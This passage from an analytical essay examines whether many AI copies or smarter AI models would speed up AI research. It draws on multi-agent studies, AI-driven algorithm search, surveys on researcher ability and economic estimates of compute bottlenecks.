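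Because the budget was fixed, each member of a team got fewer steps than the single agent, and part of the damage in Minecraft came from splitting the work into pieces that were too small. A lab with free copies could give every agent the full number of steps, or ignore the extra agents. The study therefore shows that teams are often a bad way to use a limited budget, but it can't show that free copies would do harm.

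*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did better than teams on questions that require several linked facts when both could use the same number of thinking tokens. The paper's theoretical argument is that a summary one agent writes for another can't contain more information about the answer than the original did, so an agent that has seen everything and uses it perfectly is at least as good as a team that passes messages. Real agents don't use everything perfectly, though, and GPT-2's context is so short that the relevant material often wouldn't fit into a single copy, so a team would at least have access to more of it.

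Copies of one model also tend to agree with each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this by converting a team of N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two. In debates among 30 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, the effective size levelled off at about 1.2 on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems. When the copies reconsidered their own answers without seeing anyone else's, the effective size on maths problems rose to about 6, but many of the additional answers were different mistakes.

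Debate improved accuracy, apparently because it made agents reconsider their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave agents other agents' answers to completely unrelated problems. On the maths problems, this worked about as well as asking the agents to reconsider their own answers, which suggests that the discussion itself didn't help. Only teams made up of different models exceeded the ceiling, which fits the exception in the *Superintelligence 5* guide that human groups benefit from people who know different things.

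Other results are more favourable to teams. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found that a small model coordinating a few specialised small helpers could beat much larger single models on tasks that required tools, even when the larger models also had the tools. Performance improved most when the coordinator reasoned at length, while lengthy reasoning by the helpers improved it little or made it worse. So the team's performance depended mainly on how well the coordinator could reason.

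Models may also have to learn how to work in teams. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) tested a model on difficult web searches. Before it was trained to delegate, the model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% when it could assign work to a swarm of agents on the same budget. After training, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with the same number of agents available.

A good way of sharing work can also make much larger budgets useful. *WybeCoder* (2026) used GPT-5 to write programs together with proofs that they work. When agents worked through a problem step by step, starting a second independent attempt became better than continuing the first after about 22 calls to the model. With a system that split each proof into smaller goals and shared the results, that point came after about 1,200 calls. The agents had a proof checker to catch mistakes along the way, while the debating teams had no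 such check to rely on.

### Agents that search for better AI

The most relevant experiments for an intelligence explosion are those in which AI looks for improvements to AI. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs, tests the results and builds on the best ones. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it made an important part of the software for training Gemini 23% faster, and it found a better way to schedule jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. The 23% speedup applies to only one part of the software, so the effect on the whole training run is smaller. If that part took up a tenth of the training time, the run would finish about 2% sooner.

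The roles of the model, the number of tries and the test are easier to see in Karpathy's search for faster ways to train a small GPT-2 model. The agent made about 700 tries, and about 20 of them worked, each saving on average only about half a percent of the training time. With a single try, the agent would most likely have found nothing. Without a test, Karpathy couldn't have told the 20 good changes from the 680 useless or harmful ones. And a model that couldn't write working code would have produced nothing worth testing. The gain can't be divided into percentages for each part, because each is useless without the others.

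The test in this experiment was also imperfect, because the score from a five-minute training run depends partly on luck. Some of the successful changes only altered the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training, and these look very much like the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues describe. Karpathy reported that the changes added up and improved the full program, so most of them were probably real improvements. But with 70,000 tries instead of 700, a five-minute test would accept many more changes that scored well by luck.

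More recent systems make it harder to separate the effect of more tries from that of a better model. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training its model as it searches, so its later tries come from a different model than its earlier ones. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made a piece of software used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task thought its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better".

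None of these projects compared many agents working together with the same agents working alone. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a physics problem. Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 tried to design materials, on paper, in which an exotic state of electrons would be as robust as possible. Every design was checked with a standard calculation that takes a lot of computing power. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in leaderless swarms of up to 48 that shared ideas on a message board.

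Starting from one design, the best swarm improved robustness by a factor of 10.8, while six isolated agents improved it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2. Starting from another, the best swarm reached 16.3, while three of the six isolated agents never found a design that passed the checks and the other three reached 3.6, 7.5 and 11.5. Each swarm member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but a whole swarm could still use many more in total. Also, 18 or 48 isolated agents would have had more chances than six to find a good design by luck.

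The records of one 18-member swarm help separate the effect of numbers from the effect of communication. In the first two hours, the swarm tried 38 different strategies, while two isolated agents tried six between them. That is about two per agent in the swarm and three per agent outside it, so the swarm's greater variety came from having more members. The isolated agents almost never combined ideas. The largest gains required changing two sets of properties at once, which 45% of the swarm's designs did, compared with fewer than 1% of the isolated agents' designs. One agent in the swarm found a small gain, another improved on it, and a third merged the discoveries of six agents into a single search that produced most of the final result. All of them were copies of a model that could read the others' findings and recognize which were worth combining.

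## How many copies is a smarter researcher worth?

A slightly smarter researcher is probably worth a few extra copies, but a much smarter one may do work that no number of copies could match. Modellers who count researchers still have to choose how many copies a smarter researcher is worth. One way is to estimate this for a small gain in ability and assume that every later gain is worth the same number of copies.

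A reader of Davidson and Houlden's report challenged this approach on an online forum. The report uses data about fields that gained more human-level researchers, and nobody has comparable data about researchers far smarter than people. The reader thought that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances each month that no number of humans could make in a month, except perhaps by something more like brute-force search than thinking. If so, a model based on the number of copies would leave out what may be the main cause of the explosion.

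The reader also imagined a person who could memorise and understand the entire internet. That person would approach AI research in a way nobody had tried, and might find many easy discoveries that the rest of the field couldn't see, like a picker who can reach untouched branches of Cunningham and Shetty's apple tree. Data on how quickly ordinary researchers run out of ideas wouldn't predict this person's first year of work. Each new AI that becomes the smartest researcher so far might be in the same position.

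### Davidson's chain of small steps

Davidson agreed that much, and probably most, of the progress would come from smarter AI, because by that stage a lab would already have so many copies that more would add little. But Davidson thought the model could still include smarter researchers if it converted each step up in intelligence into an equivalent number of copies.

The method starts with a difference in ability small enough to measure. Some number of average researchers can match one who is slightly above average, even if perhaps no number could match a genius. Davidson's example uses standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ; someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of the group. The example assumes that making all the researchers one standard deviation better speeds up progress as much as tripling their number, and that either change makes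 progress 1.5 times as fast.

The next step is to assume that every further standard deviation does the same again. After k standard deviations,

pace = 1.5^k

equivalent number of researchers = 3^k

A tenfold increase in pace then requires about 5.68 standard deviations, since 1.5^5.68 ≈ 10. In the model, this is equivalent to multiplying the number of researchers by 3^5.68, or about 510.

Davidson doesn't think 510 average researchers could do the work of one such genius, and accepts that perhaps no number could. The method only requires that each standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5.

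### Do the two errors cancel?

Davidson admits that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions. It treats greater ability as extra copies, and it assumes that each extra copy helps as much as the last. Davidson hopes that these errors roughly cancel, because real copies would stop helping at some point, but most of the "copies" in the model are really gains in ability, which might keep helping.

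If all the gains are in ability, the errors cancel exactly. Suppose one standard deviation were worth ten times as many researchers instead of three, but still gave 1.5 times the pace. A gain of 5.68 standard deviations would then count as about 480,000 times as many researchers. But each doubling of researchers would count for less, because it would take ten times as many to get 1.5 times the pace. The predicted pace would still be tenfold, so the number of copies assumed per standard deviation doesn't affect the forecast.

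This conversion works only if the modeller uses the same duplication exponent λ throughout. In Davidson's example, tripling the number of researchers makes the pace 1.5 times as fast, so λ is about 0.37. If a modeller used that value to convert ability into 510 copies, then used a λ of 0.6 in the equation for the pace, the pace would be about 42 times as fast instead of ten times.

The errors also don't cancel for real copies. With λ at 0.37, a lab that runs 1,000 times as many copies of the same model should progress about 13 times as fast. If real copies can't raise the pace more than fivefold, the forecast is too high, and no gain in ability makes up the difference. The method is therefore safest for a lab that uses its efficiency gains to build smarter models, but the standard counting model describes a lab that uses them to run more copies.

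The assumption that each standard deviation helps equally matters even more. If each one multiplies research speed by 1.5, ten standard deviations make research 58 times as fast. If the effect on a logarithmic scale instead shrinks by 10% with each standard deviation, research is only 14 times as fast. If it grows by 10% each time, research is about 640 times as fast.

The little evidence available favours constant returns, at least among people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked 12 people how much better the best researchers are than others at choosing experiments. Their answers implied that the gain per standard deviation was 0.95 to 1.01 times as large between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, depending on how many researchers the group assumed there were. So few estimates, all about human researchers, can't establish what happens at twice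 the human range. If the forum reader's argument about untouched branches is right, returns could rise there. Davidson found the argument interesting and suggested checking whether the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the very best is unusually large.

The chain also fails if it is extended down to GPT-2. If each standard deviation below a capable researcher divides a copy's value by three, a model 20 standard deviations below is worth about one 3.5-billionth of a researcher. Because that value is still above zero, enough copies would produce the counting model's unlimited speed-up. Davidson applies the method upwards, to AI that can already do all the research.

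### Estimating the price

The 1.5 in the example is only an illustration. Under Davidson's median assumptions for the actual model, ten times as much effective training compute makes research 4 times as fast by making the AIs more capable. Davidson then checked this figure against a survey of AI researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe the survey in *Takeoff Forecast*. They ran it for AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was only as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first company would progress 6.25 times as fast. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25,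 which leaves about 1.9 for everything else.

The survey answers are guesses about hypothetical companies by eight acquaintances of the forecasters. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a factor of 4 before they saw the results, so the answers didn't just repeat their own view.

To use the survey, Davidson also needed an estimate of how much compute it takes to turn a median researcher into a top one, and used one by Greenblatt. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a version of this estimate, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute might add 1.2 standard deviations of ability, triple the number of copies and make them 1.25 times as fast. It puts the gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers at about 3 standard deviations. Closing it would take two and a half tenfold increases. If they raise the pace 6.25-fold in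 total, each one raises it about 2.1-fold (6.25^0.4 ≈ 2.1). Davidson's own calculation gave 2.2.

Davidson's first estimate was 1.5 because it used the wrong figure from *Takeoff Forecast*. Raising everyone to the level of the best employees would help a real company less than an all-median one, because a real company already employs some top people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the real company would get half of the all-median company's gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Davidson used 2.5, but another forum reader pointed out that all copies of an AI model have the same ability, so upgrading the model is like going from an all-median company to an all-top one. Davidson changed the figure to 6.25, which raised the estimate to 2.2.

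There is still a large gap between 2.2 and 4. Part of it may come from the extra copies and speed in Greenblatt's estimate, since a lab that spent everything on ability would gain more than 1.2 standard deviations. The reader who found the mistake thought 4 was within reasonable uncertainty. Davidson conceded that the model may give too much weight to ability, but noted that the survey-based figure, combined with the model's other assumptions, implied that a lab would gain more from running twice as many copies than from doubling its effective training compute. This seemed wrong to Davidson, and it is hard to reconcile with developers' strong preference for better models over cheaper ones.

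How many copies a smarter researcher is worth also depends on how much extra copies help. If a gain in ability makes research s times as fast, s^(1/λ) times as many copies would have the same effect. The table applies this formula to the estimates above for three values of λ: 0.6, from earlier examples; 0.37, from Davidson's illustration; and 0.32, which follows from a guess by Kokotajlo and Lifland that 30 times as many researchers would make progress three times as fast.

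| Gain in ability | Effect on pace | Copies if λ = 0.6 | Copies if λ = 0.37 | Copies if λ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, in Davidson's example | 1.5× | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the effective compute, survey-based check | 2.2× | 3.7 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Ten times the effective compute, Davidson's assumption | 4× | 10 | 42 | 76 |
| From an all-median company to an all-top one | 6.25× | 21 | 140 | 310 |

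A company of only top researchers would therefore be worth anywhere from 21 to 310 companies of only median researchers, even if everyone agreed on the survey result. The 0.32 probably overstates how many extra researchers it takes to make up for lower ability, because Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind a lab whose researchers already worked 30 times as fast and were short of computing power for experiments much of the time. Extra people would help more in an ordinary lab.

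Copies of the best researcher may also be worth less than a company full of different, equally good people, because the copies would all share that researcher's blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "wild" guess is that these shared blind spots would multiply the pace by between 0.28 and 0.95. At 0.28, the loss would more than cancel the 2.5-fold gain from raising everyone in a real company to the level of the best.

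### Beyond the best human

The figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on tests such as the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved by about one standard deviation on programming contests and competition maths. Other comparisons give higher figures, though like the exams and contests, they don't measure the ability to do research. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and a Go program's progress during training suggests 2 to 4.

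Redwood Research applies the estimate to a millionfold gain in effective compute. The AI starts slightly below the best human researchers and gains 7.2 standard deviations, which puts it about 6 standard deviations above them in most fields. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. Someone 6 above the median would be the best from 500 Earths, and someone 7 above would be the best from 400,000. The AI would be about 11 above the median, which is probably beyond what a human brain could reach.

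At Davidson's illustrative rate, 7.2 standard deviations are worth about 2,700 copies and make research about 18 times as fast. The lab gave up a factor of about 250 in copies and speed to get them, so it would come out well ahead with the smarter model. But this result depends on extending a trend well beyond the available data. Redwood Research finds it plausible that returns fall sharply just above the human range, even though there is no sign of this among people.

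Go suggests that very large differences in ability are possible. Redwood Research expects that the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths. Recruiting more players, even champions, wouldn't produce an equally strong team. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programs can practise against themselves millions of times. An AI can't practise choosing research directions nearly as easily.

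### Research taste as a separate quantity

A model can give ability its own variable instead of converting it into a number of copies. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) does this by tracking research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It contrasts this with Davidson and Houlden's focus on efficiency, and predicts that better taste will be the main cause of a software intelligence explosion if one happens.

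In this model, research effort is a product of two things:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput, the amount of experimental work the lab gets done, depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments. Useful coding labour grows with the number of copies raised to a power λ of about 0.5, so four times as many copies supply twice as much. Taste determines how much the lab learns from each experiment. The lab's overall taste is an average, and AI replaces only the people whose taste is worse than its own. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would therefore leave the lab's taste unchanged.

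Under this model, the forum reader could also be right. The group's 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is 2 to 201 times. If the true limit is 10 times, an AI with 16 times the taste of a median researcher would learn more from the existing experiments than a median researcher could learn with any number of coders helping to run more.

The first version of the model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and the 99.9th-percentile researcher's at 3.7. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53 (3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.53), almost the same as the 1.5 in Davidson's example. The models therefore assign fairly similar values to a slightly better researcher, and differ mainly in whether copies could replace that researcher.

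Averaging may undervalue the best people. If three researchers in a thousand have a taste of 3.7, they raise the company's average by less than 1%. In a real lab they might set the direction for everyone else, and then their taste would affect every experiment. The model's developers accept this criticism and add that their model omits any benefit from combining human taste with AI taste. A more basic doubt is whether taste is a separate skill at all, since coding and taste could be two ends of one scale that runs from small tasks to large ones.

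METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate intelligence from the number of copies, so it uses its model only to forecast when AI will automate research, not how fast progress will be after that.

### Could better taste cause an explosion by itself?

Suppose a lab's chips and coding labour stay fixed, and only the taste of its AI improves. If m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β is the difficulty exponent, then

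growth rate of efficiency ∝ A^(m−β)

The equation has the same form as the one for copies, with m in place of λ. With the number of copies fixed, progress therefore accelerates if m is larger than β and slows if m is smaller. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity. It happened in 38% of simulations with the parameters Eli Lifland chose for the first version.

Supporters of this idea argue that taste has a lot of room to improve. The best researchers seem to have perhaps ten times the taste of someone at the 90th percentile, with brains about the same size and about as much experience. If such small differences in the brain produce such large differences in taste, people are probably nowhere near the limit. *Takeoff Forecast* therefore assumes that the best possible AI could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the top humans. An AI with enough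 taste might need few new experiments, because it could learn most of what it needed from old ones.

A lab can also train a model for taste by asking it to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments and then checking the predictions. No human researcher gets that much feedback. The lab could then skip experiments whose results the model can already predict.

On the other hand, taste may depend heavily on experience. A researcher learns what works by running experiments, and some of that knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. An AI that had read every textbook would get a large one-time boost, but would then need new experiments to keep its judgement current. If taste goes out of date quickly, it can't improve far beyond what recent experiments support, and m would be lower than a comparison of human researchers suggests.

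The model's parameters have shifted toward faster progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three forecasters' separate estimates of the slope, which determines how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and of how much better a top researcher's taste is than a median researcher's.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher compared with median |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2.3 (previously 2.1) | 4 (previously 3.7) |
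| Brendan Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 |

Lifland and Halstead drew on a new test of research taste by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. This is more direct evidence than the surveys because it measures what a model can do. However, the test covers only tasks with checkable answers, which excludes deciding what a lab should work on for the next two years. In the same update, the group began to account for the time it takes to train a new model before better algorithms can improve its taste, which made very fast explosions less likely.

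Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extrapolated the recent growth in AI's taste linearly. The line reaches the level of the best human researchers in July or September 2027, depending on whether they include uncertainty about the parameters. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the latest estimates of AI's effect on the pace of progress. In the median simulation of these, AI's taste matches a median researcher's in September 2026.

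Those estimates came from METR, which judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4%, so their model underestimated the current speed-up. But the faster pace could come from better taste or from a great deal of extra coding by AI with mediocre taste. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that taste is widely discussed as the main remaining limit, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

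### Evidence from human talent

AI companies pay some researchers as if each were worth many others. According to Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers*, postdocs earn around $50,000 a year, while the most sought-after researchers earn over $30 million. The obvious explanation is that the highest-paid researchers are far better, perhaps because they have better taste or are good at making risky training runs succeed.

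Pay can also differ enormously when skill differs only a little. OpenAI's research compute budget was $5 billion in 2024. Someone who made that budget 1% more productive would have been worth $50 million, even if a slightly less able colleague could have made it 0.9% more productive. So a salary 600 times a postdoc's doesn't show whether 600 postdocs could do the job. It mostly reflects how much computing power a good decision can affect. A smarter AI model would have the same advantage, and a lab could put a copy of it on every project, whereas a human star can work on only a limited number.

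Scientific output is very unequal too. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two and only one had ten. But counting papers treats ten papers by ten people as equal to ten by one person, so it can't show whether many ordinary papers are worth one great one. Successful scientists also attract more money, students and collaborators, which helps them publish more. Copies of an AI model would start with the same ability, and a lab could give them equal resources, so this part of the inequality might not arise among them.

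The deaths of leading scientists offer a better test, because they remove the star and leave everyone else. In a 2010 paper, the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. They found that the stars' collaborators suffered a lasting 5 to 8% fall in quality-adjusted output. The collaborators couldn't easily replace what they had lost, but they still produced most of what they had before.

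In a second study, published in 2019, Azoulay and two co-authors followed whole research areas after 452 such deaths. The stars' collaborators published less in these areas, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The areas therefore kept advancing, often in new directions. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive.

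This is evidence against the view that a field depends on one irreplaceable mind. It is weaker evidence that numbers can replace ability, because the newcomers were trained scientists, some probably as able as the star, and could build on the star's discoveries. A lab with unlimited copies of a weak model has no such newcomers. The study also suggests that a million copies of one very good model could crowd out better ideas, much as a dominant scientist does, if they all favour the same approach.

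In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries chose the World's moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

Chess ratings allow a rough comparison with the counting equation. Kasparov was rated about 2,850, so a club player rated 1,500 would face odds of about 2,400 to 1 against beating him. If strength added up, 2,400 such players would be Kasparov's equals, and 50,000 would be favourites by about 20 to 1. The 50,000 people who played him by vote lost, although a single game can't rule out bad luck, and many of them didn't vote on every move.

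The World did far better than its typical member would have done alone, and voting wasn't the main reason. Four strong young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, helped organise the team's analysis. Members compared ideas on a public forum and checked variations with chess programs. The crowd could explore many lines of play, and people with much better judgement than the average voter helped it choose among them.

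Identical copies of a weak model would have no equivalent of Krush. They could explore just as many lines, but they would have to judge the results with the same limited understanding, and a vote would often repeat a shared mistake. However, chess is harder for a crowd than research in one respect, because the team has to agree on a single move each time. A lab can try several ideas at once and keep whichever works, as long as it has the computing power to test them.

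## How much do extra copies help once a model can do research?

The first extra copies of a model that can do research would speed up a lab a great deal, but each further copy would add less. Some copies would repeat each other's work, and all of them would need chips from the same limited stock to test their ideas. Each copy would still contribute something, unlike a copy of GPT-2, so the total benefit depends on how quickly the contributions shrink.

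### Copies with the same ideas

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they tend to propose the same solutions to a problem. Suppose a field has 100 promising directions, and each of 100 researchers picks one at random. They cover about 63 directions, because some researchers pick the same one. Suppose instead that the researchers are copies, each with a 90% chance of picking one of the same five favourites. A hundred copies cover only about 15 directions, and it takes nearly a thousand to cover 63.

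A lab could avoid much of this by giving each copy a different research direction. But someone has to list the directions, and a model that tends to pick the same five may leave out good ones.

Copies can also share what they learn. They can read each other's notes, as the swarm of materials designers did, and a lab can train the next version of the model on records of their work, so that every copy of it has the lessons. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a group of Claude agents that shared findings while working on a safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000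 of computing.

If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours on the problem. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with agents working alone, so readers can't tell how much the sharing helped. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Ord describes a case in which the gains from sharing ideas outweigh the losses from duplicated work. Each researcher's output rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Going from 1,000 copies to a million then multiplies total research output by 2,000 instead of 1,000. Ord thinks a small amount of duplication could easily cancel this effect.

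### Guesses about λ

The duplication exponent λ describes the net result of these effects. Nobody has measured it for copies of an AI model, so the values in use are mostly guesses. Erdil and colleagues often couldn't distinguish it from zero even for human researchers.

Some newer guesses come from an argument about Anthropic's productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the observed gain, or roughly 40 times the productivity. Redwood Research is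 very sceptical of this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough.

Each guess implies an exponent. If a fivefold increase in labour doubles the pace, for example, the exponent is 0.43, because 5^0.43 ≈ 2.

| Source | Guess | Exponent | Effect of 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | 40 times the labour doubles the pace | 0.19 | 3.7 times the pace |
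| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 30 times the researchers triple the pace | 0.32 | 9 times the pace |
| Redwood Research | 5 times the labour doubles the pace | 0.43 | 20 times the pace |
| AI Futures Project | 4 times the copies double useful coding labour | 0.5 | 32 times the useful coding labour |

The two guesses about Anthropic concern people who work faster. Extra copies should help less than these exponents suggest because, unlike faster workers, they get in each other's way.

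Only the AI Futures Project's figure covers duplication alone; the others also include time spent waiting for experiments. If a lab doubles its staff and hardly speeds up, the new staff may be repeating old work, or they may have too few chips. The lab can't tell which from its overall pace, and the two problems have different remedies.

### The shortage of chips for experiments

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out the case that a limited supply of chips would hold back such an explosion. A huge workforce could plan its experiments better, but after that the pace of progress would depend on the chips available to run them. Each advance would also need more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow down if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

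Economists make this precise with a formula for the pace of progress:

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, and both start at 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, more labour can therefore never raise the pace above 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. If σ is 0.83, for example, ρ is about −0.2 and the limit is about 2^5, or 32 times the starting pace.

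| σ between labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

These figures don't account for duplicated research. If λ is 0.6 and applies to labour and compute combined, the limit of 32 falls to about 8 (32^0.6 = 8).

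Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Other estimates from across the economy range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which give limits of about 2 to 100. The limit is the same whether the labour comes from more researchers or better ones, because the formula combines both into a single quantity, L.

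Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, while an explosion could change it by a factor of a million. They also tend to cover short periods, and studies of longer periods find values closer to 1. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because, when a factory doubles its workforce but not its machines, the workers get in each other's way until managers find a better way to use them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

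The lab may also be able to run more experiments on the same chips over time. If algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which also grow. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of computing, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is a good reply, though the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have partly made up for the lost capacity.

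Davidson also thinks the limits are too low. Unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, options with no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases these judgements on conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could disagree.

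Davidson also objects that the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers but ignore the effect of smarter ones, who choose better experiments. Suppose a lab's chips can test 700 ideas a month, and one idea in 35 works, as in Karpathy's experiment. The lab finds 20 improvements a month. With ten times as many copies of the same model, it has more ideas but can still test only 700, so it still finds 20. If a smarter model's ideas work one time in seven, the lab finds 100 with the same chips. Davidson's objection is therefore a reason to expect more progress from smarter models, but not from extra copies of the same model.

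A reader of the post raised a different objection to the formula by imagining an AI company with today's chips and a single slow employee called Bob. If Bob's company is the starting point, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than Bob does, but real companies already exceed that limit by far. The formula gives a sensible limit only if labour and compute happen to be in balance today. The reader thinks that would be an astonishing coincidence, since compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and labour by only three or four.

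That criticism applies in both directions. Extra copies will help more than the table suggests if labs today have more chips than their staff can use well, and less if labs are already short of chips.

OpenAI offers a little evidence about this. In August 2026 it put security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and the computing used for reinforcement learning experiments on models of that class fell by 59% within a week. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published that September, reports that a rise in experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop. The researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, as one would expect in a lab short of chips, but the figures don't show how useful those experiments were.

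A lab with too many copies and too few experiments can also move chips from running copies to running experiments. If it starts with half of its chips on each, this shift can at most double the experiments.

Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion happening despite the shortage of chips at 10 to 40%. Such an explosion would mean effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Within his range for σ, he expects the shortage to make little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. The table suggests it matters a bit sooner. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is 32 times the original if σ is 1 and 10 times if σ is 0.83.

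### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of computing and the amount of computing used for research.

Their method assumes that a company buys whatever mix of staff and computing gives it the most research for its money. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more of it per employee, and the size of this response reveals σ:

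ln(research compute / staff) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company uses 2^σ times as much computing per employee. If σ is 0.5, it uses 1.4 times as much, so computing's share of the budget falls. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, and the share rises.

The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This version of the model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

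Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as their company's largest models. The number of these experiments depends on research compute divided by the training compute of those models. As the models grew, each experiment needed more compute, and its cost rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that their staff could do little without them. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

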